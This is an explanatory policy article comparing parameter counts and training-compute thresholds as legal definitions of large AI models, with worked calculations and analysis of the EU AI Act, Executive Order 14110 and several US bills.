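# Parameter counts and training compute as legal definitions of large AI models

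## What parameters and training compute measure

Large general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can translate, write software and answer questions, although their developers did not build them for any one of those tasks. Since 2023 governments have been writing rules for the largest of these models. To define which models the rules cover, they have mostly used either the parameter count, which is how many numbers the model stores, or training compute, which is how much arithmetic went into producing it. Bills in Vermont would set a threshold of 10 billion parameters. The European Union's AI Act begins its stricter tier at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used 10^26. Parameter count and training compute both measure size in some sense, but they measure different things, as a short calculation shows.

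### Parameters, tokens and operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as a large number of numeric values arranged in a certain way. Those values are the model's parameters, and training means showing the model data and adjusting them. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 124 million parameters. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses this version to explain where the count comes from. The model represents each piece of text as a list of 768 numbers and passes the list through 12 identical blocks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the number of parameters in such blocks, about 12 × blocks × (list length)², which comes to about 85 million here. The other 39 million are in the lookup tables, or embeddings, that turn text into lists.

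Kaplan and colleagues exclude embeddings from model size, but the advertised 124 million parameters of the smallest GPT-2 model include them, so a parameter count can have two defensible values. The difference becomes a smaller share of the total as models grow, because the parameters in the transformer blocks increase with the square of the token vector's length, while the embeddings increase only in proportion to it. Both counts describe the finished model. At 32 bits per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 40 gigabytes of memory, however long it was trained.

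Developers measure training data in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. Kaplan and colleagues used 16.2 billion words of web text, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. American legal texts usually count integer operations as well. The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second; *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that theoretical rate, a thousand such chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations.

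Legal texts also need a term for the kind of model they cover. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a foundation model as a general-purpose model that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The nearest term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model".

### From parameters and tokens to compute

The simplest case is a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Training runs each token through the model twice. In the forward pass the model produces a prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. In the backward pass the computer works out how each parameter ought to change to improve the prediction. That takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations more. The sum is six operations per parameter per token, and for a whole training run:

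training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues introduced this estimate in 2020, and it is still the one people use. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) splits the factor of six into the same two and four. "Tokens" here means tokens processed, including repeats. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026) notes that a token the model sees in two passes over the data counts twice.

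The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in its context, the stretch of text that the model handles at once. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that this computation is a small part of the total as long as the list of numbers representing each token is longer than a twelfth of the context length. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt the formula for large dense language models, but they apply the condition to the number of parameters instead of the list length. Practically any language model meets this far weaker condition, and the change looks like a mistake. It could matter for training on very long documents, where the formula underestimates compute.

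A dense model with 10 billion parameters, exactly at the proposed Vermont threshold, takes 6 × 10^10 operations to train on each token. It would therefore reach 10^23 FLOP (a lower threshold that the Commission uses) after about 1.7 trillion tokens, 10^25 after about 167 trillion and 10^26 after about 1,670 trillion. The table compares this model with ones ten times smaller and ten times larger.

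| Parameters (dense model) | Tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP | Tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP | Tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16.7 trillion | 1,670 trillion | 16,700 trillion |
| 10 billion | 1.7 trillion | 167 trillion | 1,670 trillion |
| 100 billion | 0.17 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 167 trillion |

Some of these amounts are realistic and others are not. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), and the largest amount in the Commission's worked examples is 36 trillion. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than twenty times the lowest of the three thresholds and less than a quarter of the middle one.

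Parameter count is only one factor in training compute, and the other, the number of training tokens, can vary a great deal. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, uses 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 threshold. In another, a model with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, uses 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and exceeds it. A parameter threshold between those two sizes would cover only the first model, whereas the compute threshold covers only the second. More generally, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, model size and token count draw on the same training budget, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens.

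### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. Parts of the network exist in many alternative versions, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The total parameter count includes all the experts, while the active count includes only those used for a given token, plus the parts of the network that every token passes through. Idle experts perform no arithmetic, so the formula uses active parameters instead of total parameters.

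*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) checked this substitution against a fuller count that adds up the operations of each component. The two agreed closely whether the model left few or most of its experts idle, and the agreement improved as models grew. So a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion total parameters and 10 billion active ones needs about as much compute per token as the dense 10-billion model above, and reaches 10^23 FLOP at the same 1.7 trillion tokens. If a statute refers only to "parameters", without specifying total or active, this model could be counted as having either 100 billion or 10 billion.

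Developers have a reason to build models like this. Abnar and colleagues found that for a given amount of training compute, as the share of idle experts rose, the best models had more total parameters and fewer active ones, and they predicted better. The experiments were small (one of the compute levels was 10^20 FLOP), so the results may not hold at the scale that legislators care about. They do show that the total parameter count can increase while training compute stays the same.

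### Models made from other models

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, to fit it to a task or make it more useful in general. It normally changes the parameter count little or not at all and adds little compute. Heim and Koessler put the usual addition at around 1 percent of the original training compute, and the largest they knew of at about 14 percent, excluding a small robotics model. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* treats about a billion tokens as typical of the smaller fine-tuning datasets. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than the rounding error in any figure given so far. A developer can therefore change what a model does without noticeably changing its parameter count or training compute.

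In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student is usually smaller, and its parameter count gives no information about the teacher. Its training compute depends on which operations one counts. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* counts six operations per student parameter for each training token, plus two per teacher parameter where the teacher scores every token. With a student of 10 billion parameters and a dense teacher of 100 billion, the teacher's share is more than three times the student's, even excluding the compute used to train the teacher. A law that relies on compute has to specify which of these operations count toward the student's total.

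### What a threshold can do in law

Legal definitions of large AI models differ more in how they use a number than in the number itself. For example, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The model had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", but it also had to be trained on broad data, be widely applicable, and perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. A model with too few parameters therefore fell outside the definition, however dangerous it was.

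If a threshold is a sufficient condition, any model that crosses it is covered, and a model below it may still be covered on other grounds. When a legislature joins two tests with "or", each is sufficient and the category widens, whereas "and" makes each necessary and narrows the category. Suppose a bill sets thresholds of 10 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's 600-million-parameter model, which meets the compute threshold but not the parameter threshold, would be covered if the bill joined them with "or" but not if it used "and".

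Under a rebuttable presumption, a model that crosses the threshold is covered unless its developer shows otherwise. The AI Act's 10^25 threshold works this way. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls it sufficient but not necessary. It is not necessary, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold on other grounds. But "sufficient" is a little too strong, because the Commission's guidelines provide a procedure for contesting the classification of models above it.

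A number has even less legal force when it is one factor among several. The Commission's criteria for designating a model include its parameter count, the size or quality of its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. No particular parameter count decides the outcome. Courts could use compute in the same way without any AI statute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a judge in a negligence case might consider it when asking whether a developer could have foreseen the harm. This approach is flexible, but developers cannot work out their legal position in advance from the number alone.

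A threshold's legal role determines what happens when the number is badly chosen. If the threshold is a necessary condition and is set too high, the regulator cannot reach dangerous models that fall below it. A sufficient condition set too low covers harmless models and provides no way to exempt them. Using the threshold as a presumption or a factor leaves room to correct both mistakes, but leads to arguments over individual cases.

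Thresholds also differ in whether they define a category of models or trigger duties. Often one threshold does both, because a statute defines a class of models and then imposes its duties on the whole class. Executive Order 14110 separated the two. Its general definition included a parameter count, but until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the duty to report to the government depended on a separate test of 10^26 operations. A model could have the parameters and dangerous abilities described in the definition without its developer having to report. Comparing the numbers in two laws therefore makes sense only if they serve the same purpose.

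How accurate a threshold has to be depends on the duty it triggers. Heim and Koessler argue that crude measures of risk should trigger cheap, provisional requirements, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model, and that costly, definitive ones should wait for better evidence. They add that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. A legislature can follow this advice by setting several thresholds. The proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes it, would have required developers of lower-compute models to register and run benchmarks, and developers of higher-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment. Wrongly placing a model above the lower threshold would give its developer some extra paperwork, while the same error at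 the upper threshold could stop the project.

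## The case for defining models by parameter count

The case for parameter count is strongest when a legal threshold only has to establish what kind of model a statute is about, and other provisions decide who has obligations. Legislators have used it several times since 2023 but have seldom explained why, so much of the case has to be inferred from the properties of the number and from how they drafted the provisions around it.

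### What a parameter count offers

A model's design determines its parameter count, so a developer who has settled how many blocks the model will have, and how wide they will be, knows before training starts which side of a threshold it will fall on. Training compute is only a projection until the run ends. The parameter count also stays the same when someone stores each parameter less precisely to save space. At 4 bits per parameter instead of 32, a 10-billion-parameter model shrinks from 40 gigabytes to 5 and still has 10 billion parameters. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (an agency of the US Commerce Department), mentions pruning, which does change the count because it removes parameters from a finished model. But pruning produces a new file, and anyone who has that file can count again.

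Counting a model's parameters takes minutes when the developer has published its weights, which for this purpose are the same thing. The file stores them in tables of known dimensions, so the count is the sum of each table's rows times its columns. In the smallest GPT-2 model, for example, the vocabulary table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, or 38.6 million parameters. The weights don't show how many tokens the developer used or how many operations the training took. A regulator, competitor or academic can therefore check a published model's parameter count without the developer's help, but checking its training compute requires training records or an estimate.

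*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes parameter count as an objective metric that people can measure and verify. The paper reports that many regard training compute as the better proxy for capability, but says parameter count has some use as a partly redundant backup. However, when a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, as the leading companies do with their strongest models, outsiders depend on the developer for both numbers, so parameter count is no easier for them to check than compute.

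Parameter count also helps to separate general-purpose models from small, single-purpose ones. A spam filter or a program that reads one type of medical scan usually has far fewer than a billion parameters, while most general-purpose language models have more than a billion. A minimum parameter count therefore excludes small models well, but it is a poor way to identify general-purpose ones, because recommendation systems that only rank videos or products can have hundreds of billions of parameters, mostly in lookup tables. A legislature that wants to regulate general-purpose models needs other conditions besides parameter count.

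### Massachusetts and Executive Order 14110

In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, State Senator Barry Finegold filed S.31 in the Massachusetts Legislature, *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023). The bill defined a "large-scale generative artificial intelligence model" as any machine-learning model with at least one billion parameters that produced text or some other output. Since practically every model produces some output, parameter count would have determined whether the bill covered a model in nearly every case. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would have qualified, and on a literal reading so would a big recommendation system. Any company operating such a model would have had to register with the state attorney general, carry out regular risk assessments, and either watermark all generated text or give users a way to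 authenticate it.

The bill also defined "parameter" loosely, as "any variable or value used to control the operation or output" of a generative model. That includes the weights, but also settings that training does not adjust, such as the "temperature" that controls how random a chatbot's answers are. A model has few such settings compared with a billion weights, so counting them would rarely have changed whether it was covered.

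Finegold gave reasons for regulation in general but did not explain the one-billion figure. In an interview carried by Governing's *Massachusetts Lawmaker Uses ChatGPT to Draft Bill Limiting Its Use*, he argued that government had failed to put guardrails on Facebook early enough and should not repeat the mistake, and he called the watermark the most important provision. Axios' *Massachusetts could rein in ChatGPT* (2023) reported that his staff had used ChatGPT to draft some of the language, so the number may have come from the chatbot. His next bill in the Massachusetts Legislature (2025) instead relied on 10^26 operations and a training cost of $100 million, and a later redraft in the Massachusetts Legislature defined a foundation model without a size figure.

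Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, made parameter count only one of several conditions that a model had to meet together to count as a dual-use foundation model. Such a model "contains at least tens of billions of parameters" (Federal Register, 2023). This threshold is ambiguous because "tens of billions" could begin at 10 billion or, since "tens" is plural, at 20 billion. A model with 12 billion parameters would meet the condition only under the first reading.

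NTIA used 10 billion parameters rather than 20 billion when it had to apply the definition in its study of models with published weights. Its *Open Model Weights Report* gives foundation models "with fewer than 10 billion parameters" as an example of what the order excluded. The Vermont bills also use 10 billion. The choice could matter for mixture-of-experts models. For example, NTIA treats Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, as a dual-use foundation model. It has about 47 billion parameters in total, of which about 13 billion are active, so it meets a 10 billion threshold on either count but a 20 billion threshold only on the total.

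This vagueness did little harm while the order was in force, because the duty to report to the government depended on a separate compute test. A statute that attached penalties to the definition would need a more precise one. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed one that uses cyber capabilities instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

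Biden's order gave no reason for its parameter condition, but it probably served as a screen. Finding out whether a model makes it substantially easier for amateurs to build a biological weapon requires experts and careful tests, and a parameter count lets an agency set aside models that seem too small to be worth testing. But a screen can discard the wrong models. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* acknowledged as a limitation that many highly capable open models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and therefore fell outside its study.

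### One billion parameters in the EU AI Act

Recital 98 of the EU AI Act treats the number of parameters as one way, among others, to determine how general a model is. Models with "at least a billion of parameters" should count as displaying significant generality if their developers also trained them on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting missing or upcoming parts of its data, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. The self-supervision condition would exclude many large but narrow systems that a parameter threshold alone would include, such as recommendation systems, which typically learn from records of what people clicked on.

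A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and guides its interpretation but does not impose duties. The EU AI Act's binding definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no parameter figure. It requires that the model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, in keeping with the Act's *Recital 97*, which calls for a definition based on "key functional characteristics".

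Negotiators strengthened the wording of the billion-parameter recital late in the process. In the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a draft of December 6, 2023, models of this kind "can display significant generality", which is almost a truism, since some of them plainly can. The final text reads "should be considered to display", which comes close to a presumption. It still works in only one direction. Nothing in the recital excludes a model with 600 million parameters, which remains a general-purpose model if it meets the functional definition. In the Massachusetts bill and the executive order, by contrast, a model below the number was out. (The Commission has since converted the one billion parameters into a compute figure for its guidelines.)

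The EU AI Act uses parameter count again in its upper tier, as one of the criteria in Annex XIII for designating a model as posing systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, the Commission can make this designation on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The annex lists the number of parameters first, with the data set and training compute as separate items, and *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of all the criteria.

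For a dense language model, any two of parameters, tokens and compute give a good estimate of the third. Parameter count can therefore serve as a backup metric for checking a developer's reported figures, though the Act does not mention this use. If a developer reports 100 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens and 10^24 FLOP for a dense model, the formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong or based on an unusual way of counting.

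### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

Less than two months after Biden's order, U.S. Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (H.R. 6881). It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, to set rules on what companies must disclose about their models' training data and operation. In March 2026, Beyer introduced a revised bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), with Representatives Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs. The definition in the 2023 bill follows the executive order's so closely that the drafters almost certainly adapted it.

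| Element | Executive Order 14110 | H.R. 6881 (2023) | H.R. 8094 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Broad data; "generally uses self-supervision" | Same | Same |
| Parameters | "contains at least tens of billions" | "generally contains at least 1,000,000,000" | Same as 2023 |
| Breadth | Applicable across a wide range of contexts | Same | Designed for generality of output, and widely applicable, adaptable or varied in its outputs |
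| Dangerous capability | Part of the definition | Part of the definition | Moved out of the definition |
| Who has duties | Interim reporting test of 10^26 operations for general models | Providers of a model with over 100,000 outputs or 30,000 users a month | Providers of a model that meets any one of four tests |

The bills give an exact number but qualify it with "generally", whereas the order gave a vague number without that qualification. The meaning of "generally contains" is unclear. A particular model either has a billion parameters or does not, so the word makes better sense as a statement about foundation models as a class, which usually are that large. On this reading, a model with 900 million parameters could still qualify if it had the other features. Courts usually try to give every word of a statute some effect, which favors this reading. However, H.R. 8094 describes its list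 as "requirements" that a model must meet, and it would be strange for a requirement to allow exceptions without describing them.

Readers easily miss the word "generally" in H.R. 8094. The law firm Alston & Bird leaves it out of a summary for clients, which describes a model that contains at least one billion parameters. A small developer who relied on that summary might wrongly conclude that the law couldn't cover a 900-million-parameter model. But the softer wording also discourages evasion. If the FTC may include a model just below the line, developers gain little by pruning a model from 1.01 billion parameters to 990 million.

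The sponsors explained their aims, but not why they chose one billion parameters. In their 2023 announcement, which the Falls Church News-Press reprinted as *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023), they promised to protect small deployers and researchers while seeking transparency from the "highest-impact foundation models". The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), repeated the promise. A 2023 press statement quoted in Whittaker's *US draft AI Foundation Model Transparency Act proposed* describes foundation models as models that, among other things, "contain billions of parameters". This suggests the drafters saw size as part of describing the technology and picked one billion as a round number near the bottom of the range.

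The parameter floor does little to protect small deployers, since many small companies and university groups run models with several billion parameters. Their protection comes from the tests that decide who has duties. The 2023 bill set these thresholds very low. A service with 1,001 users who each requested 100 outputs a month would have crossed the output threshold. H.R. 8094 drops the output test and raises the user test from 30,000 a month to 10 million. Beyer said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) that the sponsors had talked many times with model developers and tried to "minimize objections", which may explain the change.

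Under H.R. 8094 a provider of a foundation model has duties if the model meets any of these tests:

- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, consumer protection, civil rights or public health, among other interests.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month, if it is the kind of model that each user typically downloads once.
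- Its training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by the same company.

The bill therefore uses parameters to help decide whether something is a foundation model, and capability, reach or compute to decide whether its provider must disclose anything. A company that offers a 7-billion-parameter model to 5,000 customers provides a foundation model, but it has no duties unless the model meets the capability test. Moving capability out of the definition also widened the bill in one respect. The 2023 version did not treat a chatbot with no dangerous abilities as a foundation model, however many people used it, whereas the 2026 version requires disclosure from the provider of any foundation model with 10 million monthly users.

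The one-billion-parameter floor adds nothing to the compute test, since a dense model of that size could reach 10^26 operations only with more than 450 times as many training tokens as the largest of the Commission's examples. The floor does matter for the capability test, which has no other numerical threshold. Without it, the maker of any small but broadly useful model could face a dispute over whether the model performs well at tasks that bear on consumer protection or civil rights.

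Two gaps in H.R. 8094 limit the advantages of counting. It does not define "parameter", so it does not choose between total and active counts, although at one billion the choice will seldom matter for a large model. It also exempts any "fully open-source model", a term that it leaves undefined too. Outsiders can count parameters most easily when a developer has published the weights, and some of those models would be exempt anyway. (The FTC could update the user, download and compute thresholds, but the bill gives it no such power over the parameter floor.)

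### The missing training data

If one developer trains a dense 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens and another trains a dense model of the same size on 36 trillion, the second run takes 180 times as much compute and, other things equal, should produce a much more capable model. Both models have the same parameter count, so a parameter test treats them alike. This is the main objection to counting parameters, and NTIA raised a version of it against the definition it had to apply. NTIA lists training data, architecture and training procedure among the other things that determine performance. It adds that improvements in architecture and training allow newer models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to match older ones that needed more, and that the number of parameters required for advanced capabilities may keep falling.

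The objection is very strong if the number is meant to identify dangerous models. The structure of H.R. 8094 suggests a reply. A low floor combined with other conditions does not have to measure danger, only exclude things that nobody would call a foundation model. Both of the 10-billion-parameter models clear a one-billion floor, and the capability or compute test can then pick up the difference in their training data. This reply does not work for the executive order, because its floor was at least ten times higher and excluded capable models. It also does not work for the Massachusetts bill, which had no further test.

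If the other conditions largely decide which models are covered, the best reason for having a floor is that it gives people who build small models an easy way to be certain they are exempt. The meaning of a phrase like "wide range of contexts" is open to dispute, but a hospital with a 50-million-parameter model for reading scans could see at once that its model was below the floor. This benefit depends on a firm number, and "generally" makes the number less firm. Removing the word would restore the certainty, but it would also exclude the Commission's 600-million-parameter language model, whatever that model could do. A firm floor of 100 million parameters would reassure the hospital just as well without excluding that model.

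## The case for training compute and how the EU AI Act uses it

Training compute reflects the amount of training data, which a parameter count does not. Heim and Koessler argue in detail for basing regulation on compute. They regard it as a "very crude proxy" for risk, but the best available way to decide which models a regulator should examine first. The EU AI Act uses compute in roughly this way, with two thresholds that people often confuse.

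### Heim and Koessler's argument

The argument begins with scaling laws, the observed patterns in how a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) falls as developers use more compute to train it. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and its failures matter more because more people rely on it. A regulator can therefore use compute to estimate risk through three correlations, from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and the risk from a given capability depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand that misuse.

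A second advantage of training compute is that developers estimate it before a large training run, because they must reserve thousands of chips and spend millions of dollars on the run. A law can therefore impose duties before training starts, such as protecting the model from theft during training. Capability tests cannot trigger duties that early because there is no model to test yet. The parameter count is available as early as the compute estimate.

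Compute is also a single number that developers can calculate cheaply from the model's design or from their chip records. Cloud companies that rent out the chips could confirm the figure without seeing the training data or the model's design, whereas an outside check of capabilities may require access to the model and to trade secrets.

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. A benchmark threshold is easier to evade, since a developer can train a model to do badly on the test while it keeps its other abilities. Better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler class this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That distinction concerns the developer's motives and is little help to a regulator, because a dangerous model below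 the threshold is not covered in either case.

Finally, training cost rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, counting only the chips for the final training run, at a rental price they call rather optimistic. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost of reaching 10^25 at tens of millions of euros. Either sum is more than most university groups and small companies can afford. On Heim and Koessler's assumptions, however, 10^23 operations cost only about $70,000, so a threshold at that level protects far fewer small developers. The protection also weakens over time, because the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

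These properties make compute suitable as a first filter. It lets a regulator set aside the great majority of models and test the rest before deciding which safety measures their developers must take. Crossing the threshold may justify some immediate precautions, but the developer should be free to drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler compare this approach with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

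They also think that most AI rules should not mention compute. An employer can discriminate using a small model or a large one, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

### How compute compares with other measures

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures in what they call a first-pass ranking. The table shows six of them.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training | Outsiders can verify |
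|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Amount and quality of training data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
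| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

The ratings are Heim and Koessler's own judgments, and they say that many need empirical work. Compute ranks first even though other measures track risk better, because those measures are harder to obtain, easier to manipulate or available only after training. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest adding some of them later in the process, such as capability evaluations to find the most capable models and user numbers to find the most widely used.

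Parameter count is nearly as good a measure as training compute. It rates equally well for ease of measurement, early availability and verification, but worse for correlation with risk and resistance to evasion. A mixture-of-experts design can greatly increase the count without a matching gain in capability, and pruning can reduce it without a matching loss.

Heim and Koessler add that compute makes the parameter count largely redundant. If developers divide their compute between model size and data as scaling laws recommend, the number of parameters in a given type of model can be inferred from its compute. But many makers of small models do not divide it that way. The Commission's 600-million-parameter example was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, and its 3.8-billion-parameter example on fewer than 900. A reader could not tell from compute alone which model was larger, or which would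 fit on a phone.

### The two tiers of the AI Act

The AI Act's upper tier for general-purpose models starts at 10^25 FLOP, a threshold often mistaken for the point at which the Act begins to regulate such models. According to the European Commission's answers to questions about the guidelines, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties, but not from the last two.

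The upper tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The open-source exemption does not apply to this tier. Both sets of duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission can impose fines from August 2, 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10^23 FLOP for the lower tier, a hundredth of the better-known 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. A dense 10-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens falls between the two thresholds, so its provider would normally have to document the model but would not have to assess systemic risks.

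The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, while 10^23 appears only in the guidelines, which explain how the Commission will enforce the Act and do not bind providers or courts.

### Notifying, contesting and designation

A general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

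The second of those dates will often come first. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts and, if the estimate is above 10^25, to notify the Commission then. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider made it. A provider with a lower estimate has to keep monitoring its compute, since later training could push the total over the threshold.

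A provider that disagrees with the classification can attach its arguments to the notice. The provider has the burden of proof, and its most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the number of parameters. It also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because in its view the risks remain and the provider still has to manage them.

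The provider's duties continue while it contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the political agreement, likens this procedure to the one in the EU's Digital Markets Act that lets large platforms dispute their status as "gatekeepers". It suggests that legislators may have allowed rebuttal because they knew so little about the risks specific to highly capable models.

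The guidelines state that "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, so a given model can get out of the upper tier more easily as the best models improve. A new model no better than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would now have a strong argument for exemption, although GPT-4 was one of the few models above 10^25 when negotiators chose that threshold. This is an odd result for a rule about risk, because a model does not become less dangerous when a competitor releases a better one. The best defense is that society may have had time to adapt to models of that capability.

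The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 only if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The provider of a designated model has duties from the day the Commission informs it of the designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

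Designation matters most for a model that matches the leading ones despite being trained with unusually little compute. Such a model meets the definition of high-impact capabilities, but under the guidelines only compute currently triggers the duty to notify, so the Commission may have to identify the model on its own.

Heim and Koessler think that the Act mostly uses compute as a filter, especially because providers can contest the result. They are less sure about the duties to reduce risks and secure the model, which begin before anyone has established that the model is dangerous. They propose that the codes of practice, which spell out how providers can comply, tie particular safety measures to evaluation results.

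### How negotiators settled on 10^25

Compute entered the negotiations late as a criterion. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 would have regulated foundation models of any size. That autumn the Spanish government, which chaired the Council of member states, proposed tiers with stricter rules for the most capable models. Google (2023) told officials that thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers were unsuitable, and asked for a code of practice for the most advanced models. In November, as Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reported, Germany, France and Italy opposed comprehensive regulation of these models and favored self-regulation. The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules.

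According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a 100,000-fold range. The highest figure had already appeared in a prominent July 2023 paper on frontier AI, as an example of a simple rule for identifying potentially dangerous models.

The Future Society, a nonprofit group, recommended a lower threshold, with stricter binding rules from 10^24 FLOP upward. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that even the Parliament's stricter duties would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, which the group called negligible. This estimate weakens the objection that a lower threshold would be too expensive for developers, but it does not show that models trained with 10^24 FLOP pose systemic risks.

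By December 7, 2023, the compromise text contained a threshold of 10^25. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), relying on a report by the news site Euractiv, described an automatic "systemic" label for models above that threshold. Agence Europe reported that the codes of conduct Germany, France and Italy had wanted were kept as a supplement to binding rules.

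The Commission says in its questions and answers that the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, but it does not appear to have published a calculation behind the number. *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a news report from December 2023, attributes the same explanation to the Commission, which also said that negotiators had not discussed whether particular models such as GPT-4 would qualify. The threshold fits its aim, because Heim and Koessler placed the leading models of 2024 between 10^25 and 10^26, so it was at the bottom of that range.

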